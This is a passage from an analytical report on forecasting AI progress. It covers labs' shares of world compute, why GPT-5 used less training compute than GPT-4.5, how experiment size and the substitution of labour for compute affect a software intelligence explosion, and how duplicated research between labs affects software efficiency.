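The share doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 80% in about 4.8 years. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, after which the two companies could grow only as fast as the chip supply. In practice they would slow earlier, because other users have long-term contracts and would not all give up their chips.

These times depend on the gap between two uncertain growth rates. The table starts from the same 20% each time.

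| Growth of the leading companies | Growth of the world's compute | Years until the share doubles | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.2× | 3× | 10.7 | 21.5 |

The middle row uses the world's latest growth rate, and the last row uses OpenAI's growth rate as estimated from its spending. If the spending method is right, OpenAI has more than a decade before the ceiling matters. The five laboratories as a group would reach it sooner. They start with 38–51% of the world's compute, and if they grow 4.2-fold a year while the world total grows threefold, they would have all of it two to three years after the end of 2025.

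Once the leaders have no share left to gain, quadrupling their compute each year would require chip production to quadruple too. If cost-effectiveness improves by 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029. Since Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with almost 1% of world output, it considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop when such growth ends, because even constant spending would add chips for years.

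Money could run short earlier. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, however, it concluded in a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The largest run is also limited by the laboratory's own R&D compute. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. If a run starts at a tenth of R&D compute and grows fivefold a year while R&D compute grows threefold, after 4.5 years it uses all of the laboratory's R&D compute and leaves none for experiments. A forecaster can't extrapolate both recent growth rates for much longer than that.

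### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest case of the counts diverging came in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's later figure for 2025 is about $8 billion.

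Changes in post-training explain this. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training compute much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth as much pre-training compute and get the same performance. In its example, the new methods cut a model's pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

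OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have required more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data that OpenAI didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's.

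GPT-5 was better than the previous flagship at many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though its training run was smaller. A forecaster who followed the largest run would have expected a bigger one, because at fivefold annual growth, training compute multiplies by 2.2 in six months. After learning that the run was smaller, the forecaster would have expected a disappointing model. For example, if the run was half the size and software efficiency was tripling each year, effective compute would have fallen by 13% in six months. The product A × C can still describe GPT-5's improvement, but only if A jumped by more than its usual trend.

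The industry total would also have misled anyone who assumed the largest run used a constant share of it, since the world's chips were on course to triple that year. But the total measures what developers could do, and OpenAI could have trained a larger model if it had been willing to wait.

A forecast based on R&D compute would have correctly predicted better algorithms, because more research should produce them, but not a tenfold saving from a single family of methods or the month when it arrived. The ideas equation describes smooth progress, but the crucial discoveries came in 2024, before most of the extra spending. The R&D totals also cover everything OpenAI was developing, so they can't show how much compute went into GPT-5's methods.

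The case shows that a laboratory's final runs and its research budget can move in opposite directions for half a year, but not that they will do so for long. Epoch AI estimated that post-training compute was growing as much as tenfold every four months, and argued that this couldn't continue for much more than a year because post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the prediction could be checked if OpenAI disclosed the model's training compute.

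The industry's largest training run did not shrink either. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and set the published record for training compute, even though xAI had the least compute of the five laboratories in Epoch AI's table. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Anyone who uses the largest run as a proxy for the best model needs to know whether the data track the largest runs or the best models.

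### Dean's forecast against later estimates

In April 2025, Dean projected that OpenAI's share would rise from 5% to 20% over three years. At a steady rate, the share would be about 8% at the end of 2025, and the figures for that date allow a first test of the forecast.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18m H100-equivalents | 20m delivered, 12–16m operating |
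| Growth of the world stock in 2025 | 2.1× | About 3× |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | About 8% | 9% of delivered chips, 11–15% of operating chips |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | About 1.4m | 1.74m (90% interval 1.25–2.19m) |
| OpenAI's average over 2025 | 1m | About 0.9m |

The last estimate assumes that OpenAI grew at a constant rate between the two Decembers. The levels agree well, given that Epoch AI's intervals for most chips span a factor of two. Growth was faster than Dean expected mainly because the later estimates start lower. He put the world's stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but tripling to 20 million implies a start of about 6.7 million. He put OpenAI's stock at 460,000, compared with 386,000 in the later estimate. The world figures may differ partly because Epoch AI's data begin only in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for the other designers.

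He predicted that OpenAI's share would grow about 1.5-fold a year. This matches the estimates almost exactly, since 4.5-fold growth divided by threefold growth is 1.5. With the spending method, the ratio would be only 1.07.

The forecast for the end of 2027 also looks reasonable so far. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the delivered stock will reach about 137 million H100-equivalents. About 108 million of those would be in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 86 million if it takes two, and Dean's forecast of 100 million falls between these estimates. His forecast of who would use the chips was less accurate. He expected xAI to keep all its chips for its own use and reach 12% of the world total by the end of 2027, but its parent company has since rented capacity to Anthropic and agreed to rent more to Google.

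Dean's projections for training runs are harder to check. He projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP ending in February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4. If training runs had grown fivefold per year from Grok 4, the largest would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, a third of his figure. Dean assumed that the leading company would use all of its training compute on one model. That assumption would explain much of the gap even if he was right about how many chips the company had.

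## Whether experiments must grow with the models they inform

OpenAI's R&D compute roughly tripled in 2025, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year over the long run. If both rates continue, laboratories will have less and less experiment compute for each FLOP in their biggest runs. Whether that slows research depends on how big an experiment has to be.

Suppose a laboratory has 90 units of compute for experiments and uses 10 units for its largest run. It can run 900 trials of 0.1 units each, or nine trials as big as the largest run. A year later it has 270 units for experiments, and the largest run takes 50. Researchers can now run 2,700 trials if they can still learn what they need from trials of 0.1 units, but only five if the trials must be as big as the largest run.

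Most research probably falls between these extremes, and a single exponent, θ (theta), covers the range:

number of useful trials ∝ experiment compute ÷ (largest run)^θ

At θ = 0, a useful trial stays the same size however large the final models become, so experiment compute is the right measure. At θ = 1, a useful trial is always the same fraction of the largest run, so the right measure is experiment compute divided by the size of the largest run, called the near-frontier experiment ratio. The table assumes that each year experiment compute triples and the largest run grows fivefold.

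| θ | Yearly growth in the size of a useful trial | Yearly growth in the number of useful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3× |
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| 1 | 5× | 0.6× |

The number of trials stops growing when θ is about 0.68. At θ = 1, it falls by 40% a year. If researchers can work at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many trials, but the number still falls at the same rate.

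If experiments are the only research input and their number shrinks, software efficiency improves by a smaller percentage each year. Researchers may be able to compensate by designing and choosing their experiments better.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

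They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily a company swaps one input for another when relative prices change. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ = 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, and a company with σ = 1 doubles it. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are.

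Whitfill and Wu fitted two equations:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

K is experiment compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and T is training compute. The first equation uses raw experiment compute as the research input (θ = 0), and the second uses the near-frontier ratio K ÷ T (θ = 1).

The first equation gave σ = 2.58, which means that a company would use six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. The second gave σ = −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

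The difference matters most for a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems replace the researchers and keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress speeds up indefinitely when λ is greater than β in the ideas equation. If σ is below 1, indefinite acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

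They repeated the estimates with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

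Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

### The missing data on experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute. They took training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up each company's models for the year, and set experiment compute at one third of the total for every company in every year. The near-frontier ratio is therefore constant by assumption. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

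The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. If K is T ÷ 3, the left side becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3, and ln T is already on the right. Removing ln T from the left of a linear regression would not change the coefficient on prices. The −0.10 is therefore the coefficient on prices from a regression of headcount on prices and training compute, with the sign reversed. It shows that, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed about as many people when labour was relatively expensive as when it was cheap, but it contains no information about experiments.

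Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute equation were right, adding training compute to it shouldn't change the coefficient on prices. That test doesn't work here, because training compute is also most of what the equation is meant to explain.

The estimate of 2.58 has a related weakness. Because experiment compute is set at a third of training compute, the first equation measures how training compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to wages. But laboratories were also scaling up their models because bigger models worked better, and the estimate includes that growth as if prices had caused it.

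The second result is also hard to reconcile with hiring. If σ were zero, a cost-minimising company would keep researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion, so with a constant number of experiments it would have no reason to hire. Yet in Whitfill and Wu's data, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Either σ isn't zero, or the number of useful experiments was growing because the ratio rose or researchers learned more from small trials.

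### One to three, or nine to one

Whitfill and Wu's fraction of one third comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other development work for every dollar on final training runs that year. The two ratios differ by a factor of 28, but they probably come from the same accounts, since Epoch AI also cites The Information for its totals.

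OpenAI's accounts listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, which gives the research-to-training ratio of one to three. Epoch AI adjusts the research figure upwards, but its split differs mainly because it separates out only the final runs behind released models. By Epoch AI's figures, about $2.5 billion of what OpenAI called training spending went to runs that produced no released model.

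Whitfill and Wu applied the one-third ratio to the wrong kind of training compute. It is the ratio of research compute to all the compute OpenAI called training, but the database they used covers only the models that companies announced. On Epoch AI's figures, they should have multiplied by about nine.

If this error were the same everywhere, it wouldn't affect either value of σ, because a constant factor only changes the constant term in the equations, but a ratio that changed over time could affect both. To lift the second estimate above 1, the ratio would have to more than double each time relative wages doubled, with training compute held fixed. No one has published a long enough series to check this, but the ratio does vary. It was about 3 at MiniMax and 7 at Z.ai, and it probably rose at OpenAI in 2025, when R&D spending increased and GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

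### Whether small trials predict large models

Direct tests of small trials give better evidence about θ than company accounts do. The best-studied case is the choice of training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text. The collection that was better for 150-million-parameter models was also better for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. On several benchmarks, predictions based on the probabilities that small models assigned to answers were slightly more accurate and used 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

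Researchers can also learn more from small trials by running them differently. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) reports more than 20,000 training runs. With the usual learning rates, which set how far a model adjusts at each step, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of data was below 0.75. Lower learning rates raised it above 0.92. Here a better method replaced bigger experiments, as a high σ would imply.

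*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) also found that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large models in similar ways. But some abilities don't show up in small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) cites benchmarks on which models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests other measures for small models, because benchmark accuracy at that size is often noise. The target models in that paper and in *DataDecide* have only a billion parameters, so neither tests the much larger step to a frontier model.

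New algorithms may transfer from small models to large ones less reliably than data choices do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the innovations together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. A laboratory therefore has to test promising changes together as well as one by one.

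Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate the Transformer's advantage to 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The second change, a better balance between model size and training data, gave a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

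Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers may fail to recognise such improvements without a lot of compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found something similar. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025), he reports that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) suggests running small trials first for improvements that researchers expect to work at any scale, but researchers have to guess which ones those are before testing them.

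The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage by training a series of small models and extending the trend. A laboratory could do the same with a new design. The 352-fold estimate depends on extending that trend by several orders of magnitude, but a laboratory deciding whether to pursue the Transformer would not have needed the exact figure.

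Small experiments can mislead researchers about how to balance model size and data in large models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws that called for too little data as models grew, and Hoffmann and colleagues published a correction in 2022. Researchers have since traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used, and partly to how the team counted parameters and set up training.

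### The compute behind past innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, while Grok 4's training run used about 12 million times as much compute.

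A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that they worked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with eight H100s.

These figures are evidence that trials need not be full-size, but they omit much of the compute used in research. Barnett counted only the published experiments behind successful ideas. He left out failed attempts, later tests on bigger models and the unpublished research of closed laboratories. OpenAI's R&D chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^28 operations a year, so OpenAI either runs a great many trials or runs much larger ones than those published.

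The trend in compute used per innovation is more useful than the levels. Excluding the negligible cases, it grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. At that rate, if experiment compute triples each year, a laboratory has enough for only about 1.2 times as many innovations as the year before.

Over roughly the same years, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If bigger trials accounted for the whole increase in compute per innovation, θ would be ln 2.53 ÷ ln 4.1, or about 0.66. That is close to the value at which threefold growth in experiment compute and fivefold growth in the largest run cancel out. But researchers may also have run more trials per paper, which would make θ lower, or done their full-scale tests elsewhere, which would make it higher. Barnett found that researchers with more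 hardware used more compute, so some of the growth probably reflects the hardware they had rather than the compute they needed.

### How much a shortage of experiments would matter

In a software-only acceleration, θ has no effect, because neither experiment compute nor the largest run grows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, holds experiment compute constant while AI labour increases in proportion to software. The outcome then depends on σ.

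Tom Davidson examined this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion*. He used the same kind of production function as Whitfill and Wu, with a parameter setting equivalent to σ = 0.83. Even unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the ceiling is:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

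This gives 2 at σ = 0.5, about 3 at σ = 0.61 and 32 at σ = 0.83. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for unlimited coding labour, from 2-fold to 201-fold, corresponds to σ between 0.5 and 0.88. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are much too uncertain to narrow that range.

A commenter on Davidson's post argued that such ceilings don't fit the historical record. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit at some point. Davidson found this persuasive and raised his estimate of how well labour can replace compute. But he added that the argument is weaker if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The largest runs grew along with research budgets, so the number of near-frontier experiments has probably varied much less than compute has,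 and the historical record is a weaker test.

Better algorithms might ease the shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* points out that they have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for training runs. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that this leaves the near-frontier ratio unchanged, because the largest run benefits as much as the experiments do. The two positions are compatible. If software efficiency triples, researchers can study a model as capable as last year's with a third of the compute, but they gain nothing if they need to study models near the current frontier, because the frontier has moved too.

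Cunningham and colleagues show why the size of the largest training run could matter even with excellent algorithms. In their extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Better software helps only until A reaches T, after which further progress requires a bigger run. But they also suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. If so, θ partly reflects which algorithms laboratories choose to look for, and estimates from past data would overstate how much a compute shortage would slow them.

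### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so inference compute becomes a research input, and Cunningham and colleagues include it in their measure of research effort. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

A forecaster who estimates experiment compute by subtracting final training runs from R&D compute will also count the compute used to run coding agents. If R&D compute triples while final runs stay at 10% of it and the share used by agents rises from 0.2% to 20%, the estimate will triple, but the compute used for experiments will grow only 2.3-fold.

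Cunningham and colleagues asked how much AI has to help research before progress can accelerate without more chips or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using their estimate that software efficiency grows as fast as research effort, they found that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

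Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on reports from Anthropic's staff that they worked about four times as fast with AI after a rise of 16 points (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves. A shortage of experiment compute would reduce the gain per point.

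Their equations also imply that, if laboratories spend efficiently, the gain per point equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, about half of all R&D spending would have to go to running AI researchers to reach the threshold, leaving the rest for staff and experiments. The factor comes from older studies, so the result is only a rough guide.

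AI researchers can run short of ideas even when experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. More chips would not have helped the agents much, although the published curve comes from a single run.

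Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI researchers in more detail but deliberately leaves out limits on experiment compute. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and to do each task with less and less inference compute. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. If AI researchers also need experiments that they can't easily replace, that share is too high.

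Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the earlier estimates of σ as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

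## How much of rival labs' research is duplicated

A lab can learn something new from an experiment that adds nothing to the field because a rival has already run it. If this happens often, the combined research compute of several labs overstates how much any of them can learn.

Five laboratories of equal size, each with research input E, mark out the possible range. If all five do exactly the same work, they learn no more together than one would alone, and the useful total is E. If their work never overlaps and they share all of it, each laboratory can use 5E. In between, a laboratory's useful input is its own research plus the part of its rivals' research that spills over:

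useful input = E + s × 4E = (1 + 4s) × E

Here s is the spillover fraction. The useful input is E when s = 0, 3E when s = 0.5 and 5E when s = 1.

### Repeated work and secret work

A rival's experiment may be useless to a laboratory because it repeats work the laboratory has already done, or because the rival keeps the result secret. The formula merges the two:

s = share of rivals' work that is new × share of that new work that reaches the laboratory

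Very different industries can therefore have the same s. The last two columns show each laboratory's useful input after a change in how the industry works.

| Industry | s | If everyone publishes everything | If no one repeats anyone's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of rivals' work is repetition, none is secret | 0.5 | 3E | 5E |
| No repetition, half of rivals' work is secret | 0.5 | 5E | 3E |
| 30% is repetition, and 30% of the rest is secret | 0.49 | 3.8E | 3.8E |

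In practice, secrecy also causes repetition, since a laboratory that can't read a rival's result may have to find it again.

Repetition also depends on the number of laboratories. Suppose each one tests a random fifth of all the promising ideas. Five laboratories then cover 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, of the ideas, which is 3.4 times as many as one covers. Ten cover 89%, or 4.5 times as many as one. Doubling the number of laboratories from five to ten lowers s from 0.59 to 0.38, even if they share everything. If each laboratory instead tests only 5% of a longer list of ideas, five of them do 4.5 laboratories' worth of useful work. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that s will stay the same as the industry grows.

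### Where the parallelisation penalty comes from

Economists have long allowed for duplicated research in models of whole economies. In his 1995 growth model, Charles Jones raised research input to the power λ because people who work at the same time may make the same discoveries. Jones and John Williams used the exponent again in 1998 to study whether economies spend too little on research. Duplication can lead firms to spend too much, because each firm ignores the chance that a rival would soon have made the same discovery. Spillovers have the opposite effect, because a firm doesn't collect all the benefits of its own ideas.

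Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling simultaneous research speeds up progress by only 15%, and five times as much research speeds it up by 38%. The estimates vary widely with the method. They tend to be higher in studies that measure research by the number of workers and lower in studies that cover only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias.

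For AI research, Forethought uses a median assumption of 0.6, at which doubling research brings 1.5 times the progress. One of its calculations illustrates what the penalty applies to. AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 copies, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought gives research labour an exponent of 0.5 and applies λ only to the extra copies:

speed-up from more copies = 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8

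speed-up from faster thinking = 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Together they speed up software progress about 15-fold. The copies contribute less because they work at the same time and can get in each other's way, whereas a faster researcher can use each result before starting the next task. Chips that finish a trial sooner should likewise help more than chips that only allow more trials at once.

None of these values is a good measurement for AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones built his model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, while AI research inputs could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on parallel work. For any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments must finish before others can start. Ho and Whitfill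 describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can help, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

Data on AI progress give only the ratio of λ to β, so they can't determine λ by itself. Tadepalli has the same difficulty with his model. Software efficiency grows at the same long-run rate with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.21 as with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.63. So a forecaster who borrows the average λ of 0.2 from economics also has to assume a low β, meaning that ideas become harder to find quite slowly.

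### Crowding inside a firm and duplication between firms

Applying λ to an industry total is a problem even if λ is estimated perfectly, because the penalty then covers both crowding among researchers within a firm and separate firms repeating each other's work or hiding their own.

The table separates these by giving each firm a useful input of (1 + 4s) × E and applying λ to that input. In every row, a firm in a five-firm industry progresses 2.24 times as fast as it would alone. Since 5^0.5 ≈ 2.24, someone who had only seen the industry grow from one firm to five would fit λ = 0.5 to the industry's total input in every case.

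| Spillover between firms, s | λ applied to useful input | If one firm doubles its research, its progress rises by a factor of | If all five merge, progress rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.24 |

The merger column assumes that the combined firm shares everything internally and repeats no work, apart from the crowding that λ represents. A merger then has no effect if firms already share everything, but it more than doubles progress if the whole penalty came from barriers between firms. To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs evidence about firms whose sizes changed relative to each other.

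### The effect of a constant spillover fraction

Uncertainty about s matters less to a forecast than this might suggest. In the long run, software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Let k stand for 1 + 4s, so that useful input is k × E. Taking logarithms gives:

ln(useful input) = ln k + ln E

If s is constant, so is k, and useful input grows at the same rate as E. Software efficiency therefore has the same long-run growth rate whether laboratories share all of their research or none of it.

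The level of software efficiency does depend on s. For A to grow at a steady rate, (k × E)^λ ÷ A^β must stay constant, so A is proportional to (k × E)^(λ/β). Multiplying useful input by five multiplies A by 5^(λ/β).

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022 give a value for the ratio. They estimate that the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. As logarithmic rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, and compute gets two thirds of the weight:

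λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Whitfill and colleagues quote the ratio as 0.95. With that value, moving from E to 5E eventually multiplies software efficiency by 5^0.95, or about 4.6. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the gain in time is:

ln 4.6 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.6 years

| Change in spillover | Change in useful input | Eventual gain in software efficiency | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
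| s from 0 to 0.5 | E to 3E | 2.8× | 5 months |
| s from 0.5 to 1 | 3E to 5E | 1.6× | 2 months |
| s from 0 to 1 | E to 5E | 4.6× | 7 months |

For five equal laboratories, the two extremes are about seven months apart. A forecaster who starts from today's measured software efficiency doesn't need to adjust for this difference, because past duplication has already affected that level. They would need to adjust only if labs start sharing more or less of their research after the forecast begins.

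The full gain also takes time to arrive. If useful input suddenly rises from E to 5E and E then keeps growing at a logarithmic rate gE, the ideas equation gives the gain in A after t years as:

gain = [5^λ − (5^λ − 1) × e^(−λ × gE × t)]^(1/β)

The next table uses this formula with λ/β = 0.95 and research input growing 3.2-fold a year, the rate at which software efficiency triples.

| λ | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Eventual gain |
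|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4× | 1.9× | 4.6× |
| 0.6 | 2.6× | 3.5× | 4.6× |
| 1 | 3.5× | 4.3× | 4.6× |

Although the ratio λ/β determines the eventual gain, λ itself determines how soon a laboratory benefits. If λ is 0.2, the economists' average, a sudden move to full sharing would bring forward an event forecast for two years away by only about three months.

The seven-month estimate depends on an uncertain ratio. The central values Tadepalli collects from other studies range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Full sharing would be worth about six and a half months at 0.83 and about 15 months at 1.89. The 1.89 figure also comes from Ho and Whitfill, but for that estimate they measured research by the number of published papers instead of by OpenAI's staff and compute.

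Their calculation for OpenAI includes only the company's own inputs, although they acknowledge that it also learns from outside research. Leaving out that research doesn't affect the ratio if outside inputs grew as fast as OpenAI's. They think that academic researchers and their compute have probably grown more slowly, which would mean that useful input grew more slowly than measured and that the ratio is too low. For example, if the true logarithmic growth rate of useful input was 0.9 instead of 1.15, the ratio would be about 1.2 and full sharing would be worth more than nine months. However, they note that outside ideas may be much less useful if those ideas don't work at the scale of frontier models.

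### When the spillover fraction changes

A change in s affects growth for as long as it continues:

growth of useful input = growth of E + growth of k

If labs become more secretive and s falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 over four years, each lab's useful input falls from 3E to 1.4E, a loss of 17% a year compared with constant sharing. If E grows 3.2-fold a year, useful input grows only 2.6-fold. Once software efficiency has adjusted, it grows about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. When s stops falling, growth returns to its old rate, but software efficiency ends at about half the level it would otherwise have reached, which delays progress by three and a half months.

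Projecting the slower growth beyond those four years would overstate the delay. With five equal labs, useful input always stays between E and 5E, so at a ratio of 0.95, changes in sharing can move a date by at most about seven months in total.

Mergers have smaller effects if some research already spills over. If two of the five laboratories merge when s is 0.5, the merged laboratory's useful input is its own 2E plus half of the other three laboratories' research, or 3.5E in total. That is 17% more than either had before, and it brings the merged laboratory forward by about three weeks. The others gain nothing, because they receive the same amount of research as before. If all five merge, the gain is a little over two months.

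New laboratories can raise useful input above 5E. With s at 0.5, adding five of the same size would raise it from 3E to 5.5E, a gain of almost three months. New laboratories contribute less if they test the same limited list of ideas as the existing ones. In the earlier example, where each laboratory tests a fifth of the ideas at random, going from five laboratories to ten raises useful input by a third, a gain of less than six weeks.

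Changes in labs' relative size can matter more. Dean projects that the leading company's share of the world's chips will rise 1.5-fold each year. If the company's research grew in line with its compute and no research spilled over between labs, this rise would eventually multiply the annual growth factor for software efficiency by 1.5^0.95, or about 1.47, for as long as the share kept rising.

### How soon rivals catch up

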